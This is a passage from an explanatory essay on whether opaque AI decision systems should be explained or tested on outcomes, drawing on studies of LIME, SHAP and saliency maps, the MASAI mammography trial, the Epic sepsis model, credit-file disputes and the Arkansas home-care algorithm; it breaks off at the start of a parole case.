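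The software runs the changed file through the black box itself, so the explanation is true of the model, at least for that change. But it can still be unhelpful, because a complicated model may have dozens of changes that would reverse its decision. The smallest might be $1,000 less debt, when the real problem is somebody else's missed payment recorded in the applicant's file. An applicant who already suspects an error is better off asking the bank to correct the entry and run the model again.

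For images, developers often use a saliency map. An image network gives each possible label a score. Software calculates how much a label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly (the gradient), then colours the pixels with the largest effects. Some versions average the results over several noisy copies of the image. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the picture changes step by step from a blank image to the real one. A developer could use such a map to see whether an x-ray network's output depends on the lungs or on the word "portable" in the corner.

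Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same, so they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

### Right 90% of the time

Rudin's main objection is that such explanations are not faithful to the black box. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A bank that sends a thousand of these explanations will send about a hundred wrong ones, and no applicant can tell whether hers is wrong. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

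An explanation model can match a black box's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how it works, because two models can produce the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with. An explanation model that used race could match those predictions fairly well. But if a defendant were told that the black box predicted his arrest because he is black, that would be false, since the black box never used his race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

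The 90% argument is strongest against one simple model that stands in for a whole black box, and weaker against an explanation of a single case. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" can be exactly true of one applicant without helping to predict the decision on the next, so a true explanation doesn't have to be able to stand in for the model. A wrong explanation also doesn't necessarily make the black box untrustworthy, because the bank might have good evidence from tests that the predictions are accurate.

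How much a wrong explanation matters also depends on who gets it. A developer can test it by changing the data and seeing whether the output changes. If one explanation in ten is wrong, she loses an afternoon. A rejected applicant usually can't run the model, so she may use up her appeal on a fact that didn't affect the decision.

A faithful explanation can hide an error too. The loan data in Pratama and Tseng's study included a grade from A to G, which already reflected whether the applicant had defaulted before. The black box relied heavily on the grade, so a previous default ranked sixteenth out of seventeen inputs in the attributions. An explanation based on those attributions would describe the model correctly, but it would mention the grade and leave out the default. An applicant whose file wrongly shows a default would then not know to dispute it.

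### Tests of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but a bank that uses a real black box can't check explanations this way, so researchers also look for indirect signs that an explanation is wrong.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from one of the network's later layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output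 of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised their examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some methods still produced maps that looked reasonable. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed when the weights did, but in one example the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomised. A doctor who saw the outline of a lung in a map like that could easily think the network had examined the lung. Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still describe the network badly.

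Another warning sign is that different methods often explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had run into this. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On news articles, for most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words had the same rank in both methods' lists. But when LIME and a version of SHAP explained images in terms of patches, about 95% of their top patches were the same. When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements, 86% of the answers were arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they didn't know.

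Defenders reply that methods which calculate different things ought to disagree, and Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to such differences. Suppose an applicant has ten missed payments, and the bank's model treats nine, ten and eleven the same. A method that measures the effect of a small change gives missed payments no importance, while SHAP, which compares her with the average applicant, attributes a large share of the result to them. Both explanations are correct. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one of the explanations without being told what it measures. A bank can also choose whichever explanation makes its decision look better.

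The ranking of inputs in an attribution is often more reliable than the exact numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the classifier the same but grouped one input, age, into ranges. Depending on the set-up, SHAP's attributions changed a lot in 45% to 94% of cases without any change in the predicted class, while the ranking of the inputs barely changed. So a bank's claim that missed payments mattered most may be more reliable than its claim that they added nine percentage points.

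These tests all assume that the model's owner wants the explanation to be accurate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that an owner can keep both methods from revealing that a classifier is racist. An auditor should therefore not clear a model on the basis of its LIME or SHAP explanations alone, especially if the audited company controls what the auditor can test.

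### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

The best evidence for post-hoc explanation comes from developers looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

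They then removed many of the misleading words by hand, trained the classifier again, and tried both versions on religious and atheist websites.

| | Held-back posts | New websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the first column would have chosen the worse model. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both models to people with no expertise in machine learning, most picked the better one. Other non-experts improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion in three rounds of less than four minutes each.

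A test on the new websites would also have shown that the original classifier was bad, but not why, so the developers would still have had to work out what to fix. A white-box model that counted words would presumably have exposed "Posting" as well, but the study didn't compare such a model with an explained black box. It shows that an explanation can reveal a fault that an ordinary accuracy test misses, but not that developers need a black box plus an explanation to find it.

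In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who trusted the model fell from ten to three. Twelve mentioned snow as a possible clue before they saw the explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

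Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who are among the harshest critics of post-hoc explanations, agree that they are useful for debugging. But in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they want researchers to stop relying on these explanations to make users trust black boxes, and to put more effort into checking the outputs. The evidence fits this distinction between debugging and building trust fairly well, because a developer can test any suspicion an explanation raises on the model, and an applicant usually can't.

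### Reasons written by language models

Few applicants can read a table of SHAP values, so some developers use a language model to turn the values into prose. Pratama and Tseng did this for their loan data. They gave a small language model the main factors behind a prediction and prompted it to describe how those factors changed the risk. They also limited the number of factors and removed the randomness from the model's writing, two common precautions against invented reasons.

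They then checked one case closely. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000, and the black box predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had the most weight in the attributions, nearly three times that of the next factor, but the language model's explanation left it out. The explanation instead listed the applicant's age, income, plan to spend the money on a business venture, and renting a home as reasons for the high risk. In the attributions, the first three lowered the risk and only renting raised it.

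The explanation was fluent and sounded sensible. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model fell back on general ideas about borrowers, such as that new ventures are risky, when the numbers indicated the opposite. They acknowledge that one bad case with a small model doesn't show how often this happens, and a larger model might copy the directions correctly. But the case does show that careful instructions can't guarantee a faithful explanation. They recommend that software check every explanation before anyone reads it, to confirm that it names only factors from the list, gets each direction right, and includes the most important factor. Any of these checks would have caught the mistake.

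The checks can be no more reliable than the attributions they are based on. In the same system, income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the other half, and the input that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. A language model could therefore reproduce one method's results accurately and still contradict the other's.

Good writing doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used a method of writing explanations that had scored highly for plausibility and clarity in earlier work. The explanations described a model that predicted a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also served as judges, making 2,730 judgements across five tasks.

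The explanations didn't produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy on any task. In one task, judges estimating how far off a prediction was were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one, and 45.8% with one written for a different week. These differences are small enough to be chance. The judges were slightly more confident with either explanation, so they seem to have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

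In the last task, Lukassen and colleagues fed the electricity model false figures for earlier weeks, which made its predictions unreliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable predictions without explanations and 15% with them. The explanations faithfully described how the model had used the false figures, and a clear account of the calculation seems to have made the result look more reasonable. A bank could likewise make a refusal look more reasonable to the loan applicant by clearly explaining how her two missed payments led to it, even if one of them wasn't hers.

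The judges were language models, so the study doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake. Newer models might also be more likely to flag strange figures. The result is still a reason to test explanations on corrupted data, because on ordinary weeks the judges did no worse with explanations than without. They correctly accepted 98.3% of predictions from those weeks with an explanation and 95.0% without one.

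Explanations are harder to check when a language model makes the decision itself and then gives its reasons, because there may be no separate attribution to compare them with. The reasons are output from the same black box, and they can be convincing without describing what led to the decision. They are even weaker evidence when someone is trying to make a bad decision look acceptable.

A bank could test such a reason by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. Suppose the stated reason for a refusal is missed payments, but the model still refuses the applicant after the bank deletes them. The reason may have been false, or it may have been true but incomplete because the model refuses anyone with either missed payments or a new job. To tell the two apart, the bank would have to remove the new job, first alone and then together with the missed payments, and see which changes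 reverse the decision.

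## The case for testing results instead of asking for reasons

To find out whether a stated reason is true, the bank has to change the applicant's file and see what the model does. Some philosophers, doctors and computer scientists would instead put that effort into testing how well the decisions turn out. They argue that a hospital can use a model without knowing how it works if patients do better with it than without it.

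### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Supporters of this view often compare black-box models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have long used lithium to stabilise patients' moods and still aren't sure why it helps. They had good evidence that patients benefited, and waiting for an explanation would have left those patients untreated.

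Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, when many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, researchers gave some people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the others.

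Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who lowers a dose for a frail patient with three other illnesses may be relying on patterns she has noticed over many years and can't fully describe. She can give a reason if asked, but it may not be what led her to the decision. If a hospital rejects an accurate model because nobody can follow it, it may end up relying on judgement that is also opaque and less accurate.

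Supporters therefore want developers to specify the exact decision a model is for, just as a drug is licensed for a particular illness, and to show that the model beats current practice at that decision. On this view, the pneumonia model's forecasts for asthma patients were sound, and only the planned use was wrong. That is fair, but a trial of the model could have exposed the danger only by sending some asthma patients home.

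The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record-keeping and staff habits. A good result in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that a model will work in the next than it would be for a drug.

### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that regulators should not make post-hoc explanations a condition for selling medical AI. They do not object to white-box models. They worry that a doctor who reads an explanation from a separate algorithm will think she understands the black box when she doesn't, which they call "ersatz understanding". That could make her more confident in a wrong output.

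They also doubt that such explanations help investigators after a mistake. A modern system may pass a case through several components, each a black box. An investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each one, and no explanation is guaranteed to match what its component did. A legal requirement to explain might also force developers to give up the models that are hardest to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones for images and genetic data.

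At least for riskier devices, Babic and colleagues would rather see well-designed clinical trials that measure how a device performs when its intended users operate it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust the drugs because a regulator has examined the evidence. Babic and colleagues think doctors could trust medical AI in the same way.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model's estimate of kidney damage to choose who gets one. In that case, they would use a white-box model with rules fixed in advance, even if it were less accurate. A trial can show how well a model estimates kidney damage, but not whether patients with the most damage should come first.

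The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi also prefers testing. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), she, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that a heat map can show which part of an x-ray mattered to a network without showing whether the network responded to anything medically relevant there, and they recommended thorough validation instead. She still sees a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's write-up of one of her talks. That fits the evidence from LIME, which was strongest when developers were looking for faults.

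Other researchers think the critics go too far. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts some of the concerns but still defends explanations in clinical work. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can give doctors a working understanding of a black box and make doctors and AI more accurate together. Supporters of testing can ask for a trial of the accuracy claim, since it is about results.

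### The MASAI trial

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors spot disease is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which researchers have studied in randomised trials. The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

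The AI was a commercial deep-learning system called Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. Some images showed cancers that had been visible on an earlier mammogram but that radiologists had missed.

Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists always made the final decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests.

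*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cancers found later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
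| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms, with 44% fewer readings.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish a decrease. The AI still passed, because the whole interval is below the 20% increase the researchers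 had decided in advance to accept in return for the lighter workload.

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher in the AI group (338 out of 420, or 80.5%) than in the standard group (73.8%). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the standard group, and 11 fewer appeared later, so the AI group had 65 more known cases. Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers. Chance could account for some of the gap, but the standard group probably also contained dozens of cancers that nobody had found yet, and the trial's figures count those women as correctly cleared.

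Some of these hidden cancers will turn up at a later screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would only have led to unnecessary treatment. The results from Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because most of the extra cancers in the AI group were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But the trial's published results don't include deaths from breast cancer, so we can't yet tell how many lives the earlier detection saves.

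### What the radiologists saw

Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's risk score for every examination, not just a yes or no, both in their worklist and next to the image. For examinations that scored 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, the software could also mark suspicious spots and score each one from 1 to 98. Radiologists had instructions to read the image without these marks first, then switch them on and look again.

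A high score means that cancer is more likely than usual, and a mark shows the radiologist where to look. Neither shows why the network flagged the spot, but she can often work that out herself because she can see the spot and knows what a tumour looks like. This makes mammography an unusually favourable setting for a black box, since a loan officer who sees a 31% risk of default has no picture to check it against.

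The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. Their instructions were to call back women whose scores were in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues conclude that leaving the final decision to radiologists helped keep false alarms low. The trial's results therefore reflect the combined work of the radiologists and the AI, and they don't show that the AI could safely decide alone.

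In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's output while they were reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a high AI score sent an image to a discussion meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which a single reader plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than double reading did. They suggest that MASAI's 29% increase might be larger because MASAI used different software and its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks as they read.

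If the scores and marks helped, MASAI also supports giving doctors more than a bare recommendation. But the trial changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Until someone does this in breast screening, MASAI is good evidence that a black box can help radiologists find cancer, but not evidence that explanations would add nothing.

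### What 3,000 correct answers can't rule out

The main objection to relying on tests is that they reveal only the errors that occur in the test. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 3,000 randomly chosen patients and it makes no mistakes. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit.

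Suppose 1% of these patients, or 30 people, have a rare lung condition. Correct answers for all 30 only show that the error rate for this group is below about 10%. A model that failed one in ten patients with the condition would add only one mistake per thousand patients to the overall error rate.

To get the bound for this group down to 0.1%, the hospital would need to test 3,000 patients with the condition. If it picked patients at random, it would have to test about 300,000 people to find that many. Recruiting patients with the condition on purpose would take far fewer tests, but someone first has to suspect that the model might fail for them. A person who can inspect the model may be more likely to suspect this.

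Even a trial as large as MASAI faces this problem. How precisely it can measure the rate of missed cancers depends on how many women had cancer, and the AI group had 420 known cases. A subgroup with 1% of those cases would have about four. If screening had caught all four, the true rate of missed cancers in that subgroup could still be as high as 53%.

The trial included 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk of breast cancer, but screening found no cancers among them in either arm, so it provides almost no evidence of how well AI-supported screening detects cancer in these women. The trial also did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population it covered has an immigrant background. Its results therefore cannot show whether the AI worked less well for some ethnic groups.

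Results can also improve overall while getting worse for some types of case. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those in the standard group found 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real weakness, and there are too few cases to know which.

The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and the trial did not test that change.

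### Models that passed at home and failed elsewhere

The calculation for 3,000 patients also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows what can happen when they don't. The researchers trained a neural network on chest x-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

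The network had an AUC of 0.93 on held-back images from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on images from a third system. Networks could identify which of the two original systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. This helped predict pneumonia, because a rule based only on where the image came from had an AUC of 0.86 on the original data.

Inspection could have revealed part of this problem. When the researchers made heat maps for a network trained to recognise which hospital an x-ray came from, the maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. A developer who saw a pneumonia network using those markers would have good reason to distrust it. But she would still have had to test the network on images from a third hospital to learn how far its accuracy would fall there.

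The second example is a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert level the paper studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

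This model was a type of logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept its details secret. If Epic had published them, an outside doctor could have checked whether any of the inputs, such as an order for antibiotics, showed that staff already suspected sepsis. An alert based on such an input might come too late to help. But the doctor could not have learned from the formula that the model would miss two in three cases in Michigan. The researchers found that out by comparing the model's alerts with what happened to the patients.

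Any hospital with good records could have run the same check before switching the alerts on. The Epic case is therefore as much an argument for more testing as against secrecy. Developers often skip this step. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review, found that only a few of the studies it covered used data from outside institutions.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators of medical AI generally put more weight on testing than on explanation. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. They want developers to use data that represent the intended patients, test devices under realistic clinical conditions and monitor them after release. They also emphasise how well the person and the AI perform together, which is what MASAI measured. In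 their 2024 transparency principles, they ask developers to tell users about a device's purpose and performance, and about its logic where that information is available.

American law gives reasons a larger role in deciding which software the FDA reviews. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so a system like Transpara needs FDA clearance however well its results can be explained.

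However, clearance doesn't usually require a trial. Babic and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that most medical AI had reached the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. So a black-box device can reach patients without an explanation of its outputs or a trial of whether it helps.

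## The case that people are owed reasons, and how reasons correct mistakes

Tests may show that a bank's model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did, but a woman who was refused a loan can't learn from them whether her refusal was a mistake or what she should do next. Some philosophers and lawyers think the bank owes her an explanation even if giving one never lowers the error rate. Many also make the testable claim that giving reasons leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected, because people know things about themselves that aren't in the file.

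### A right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. began using a complex, proprietary model to rate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up Bax's question in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) and argues that people like Bax's colleagues have a right to an answer.

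She uses an account in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. A right has to protect an important interest that many people share, protect it better than the alternatives would, and not impose too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to argue for better rules, plan their lives around existing rules, and get mistakes corrected. She applies this only to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and that have serious power over their lives, such as courts, welfare offices and, in many cases, lenders.

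People would still have most of this interest even if explanations never corrected an error. Suppose the bank correctly refused the woman using its scorecard. If she knows the rules, she can apply again with three points in four months, when she will have been in her job for a year. She can also argue that the bank shouldn't count time in a job at all. But Vredenburgh's argument does depend on explanations being useful for something. She says that false ones are useless or harmful, because people who act on them change the wrong thing.

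Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state the main rules and the reasons for having them, but not every step of the calculation. A bare fact about the decision is often not enough, as Kyle Behm's case shows. Several employers rejected him for low-skilled jobs after a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might discriminate against people with bipolar disorder, which Behm had, and complained to the regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Given only the score, they wouldn't have known why an employer thought it mattered or that they could object.

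Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that are often confused. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. Suppose the bank's scorecard added a point for applying after midnight, because people who did so had defaulted more often. The woman could check the sum and still not know whether this was a fair reason to refuse her. People usually judge a rule by whether it fits what they already believe, but organisations value machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody expected. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to explain how they built the model, as well as the model itself. At the bank, the developers would say what they set out to predict, which data they used and why they kept the midnight rule, which could also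 reveal that they had chosen the wrong goal.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the moral arguments call for explanations that are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. Her objection is strong against anyone who hopes to extract reasons from a neural network, but weaker against Selbst and Barocas, because people at the bank chose the goal and the data and can be asked to defend those choices. Vredenburgh accepts that some models allow only rough explanations. But when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with the rules. Her position in those cases is close to Rudin's, though for a different reason.

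### From a wrong entry to a corrected decision

Now suppose the refusal was a mistake, because one of the woman's two missed payments belongs to somebody else. To get the loan, she has to make it through six steps:

1. **Notice.** The bank tells her that it has refused her and that a score played a part. If she thinks the loan officer simply disliked her, she won't go looking for a wrong entry.
2. **Reasons.** The bank tells her that missed payments counted against her. A letter saying that she "did not meet our standards" gives her nothing to check.
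3. **Access to the data.** She sees the entries for March and June, and recognises that the June one isn't hers.
4. **Challenge.** She sends proof before the deadline, which takes time, paperwork and some confidence that it's worth the trouble.
5. **Review.** Somebody with the power to overrule the score looks at her proof. A clerk who only checks that the points add up to four will confirm the refusal.
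6. **Repair.** The bank corrects the entry, runs the score again and makes a new decision. If it stops after correcting the entry, she still has no loan.

The share of mistakes that get corrected is the product of the success rates at each step. If 80% of the people who reach each of the six steps get through it, the process corrects about 26% of mistakes (0.8⁶). Correcting 40% would take a success rate of about 86% at every step. Better reasons raise the rate at the second step and probably at the fourth, but they don't correct any mistakes if the reviewer never overrules the score.

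The argument that people know more than their file contains also applies mainly to wrong or missing data. The woman can prove that a payment wasn't hers, but if all the entries are right and the model's prediction about her is wrong, she can't prove that she would have repaid.

### 1,001 people check their credit files

The best numbers on this route come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In its 2012 study, 1,001 randomly selected people reviewed their files from the three national credit reporting agencies and disputed any error that could affect their credit score. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results and follows up on the disputes that failed.

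| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error that could affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one file changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Got a different credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Nearly four in five of the people who reported an error got something changed. This is good evidence that people can spot mistakes in their own records. However, a change doesn't prove the original entry was wrong, because American law also requires agencies to delete disputed items they can't verify. A year later, removed information had reappeared for only 2 of 202 people.

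Most of the corrections wouldn't have mattered much to a lender. More than half of the people whose scores changed gained or lost fewer than 20 points, and nine people's scores went down. Only one in five of those who reported an error moved into a better risk tier, where they might have got a cheaper car loan. Someone with a long file and little time therefore needs to know which entries affected the decision, as well as what the file contains.

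A researcher went through the files with each participant in the study by phone, worked out which errors could affect a score, and drafted the dispute letter. The participant only had to add a few details, sign it and post it. The figures therefore show what people can correct with a knowledgeable helper, and probably overstate what people manage alone. They also support Vredenburgh's proposal that institutions should provide free experts and advocates along with their explanations.

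Even with this help, many disputes failed at least in part. The agencies changed nothing for 56 people and made only some of the requested changes for another 109. The researchers later interviewed 121 people who still had unresolved items. By then, 37 accepted that the agency had been right, while 84 still thought at least one entry was wrong. Forty-nine of the 121 said the agency never told them it was leaving the item unchanged. Another 56 remembered being notified, but 29 of them said they got no explanation. They were recalling events from about a year earlier, but their answers suggest that people needed reasons again when the agency rejected their challenge.

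### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care the state would pay for for disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. The state then switched to an algorithm that calculated the hours from answers to a survey. Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia, couldn't leave her bed and used a feeding tube. The new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. She was among the 47% of participants who lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).

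The algorithm was a kind of flowchart, about twenty pages long when printed. Its designer could follow it, but the people who lost hours and the assessors who visited them couldn't. Jacobs and another recipient sued. During the trial, the designer worked through Jacobs's answers, and a lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this mistake reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

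Ordinary appeals had not exposed these faults. According to Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, most of them on procedural grounds. Someone with cerebral palsy knew that her needs hadn't shrunk by a third, but couldn't know that the software had coded her illness wrongly. The designer understood the formula but had no reason to look at her case. It took a lawsuit to combine what they knew. The Arkansas case therefore supports the claim that affected people have information the system lacks, but they could tell only that the result was absurd and needed an expert to find out why.

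In November 2016, the judge ruled in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016) that the state hadn't given people adequate notice of how it now set their hours, but he rejected Jacobs's claim that the system lacked standards people could find out. The state rewrote its notices and started using the algorithm again. In May 2018, a state judge stopped its use because officials hadn't given the public proper notice before adopting it, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

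The replacement system found about 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the recipients' lawyer says that many of them had their care cut before they had any chance to appeal. The state settled that case in 2023. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) lists the terms, which include new notices, 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and care that continues during an appeal unless the person opts out. Continuing care may matter more than the wording of any notice, because few people who need help getting out of bed can go without it during an appeal.

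In a similar case in Idaho, review failed. Around 2011, the state adopted a formula that cut some people's home-care funds by as much as 42%, and it refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. People could appeal, but Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the recipients, told The Markup that officials would look at the result and say that questioning it was beyond their authority and expertise. Eppink (2023) testified to a US Senate committee that the lawsuit revealed corrupt data and inputs the state had never validated. A federal court ruled the system unconstitutional, but more than seven years later Eppink was still in court over the case.

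### Question 19

In July 2016 a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct as a significant concern. He had not broken a prison rule in a decade. He had been in prison for 26 years, since he was 16, for his part in a robbery in which a man died. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to for help, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

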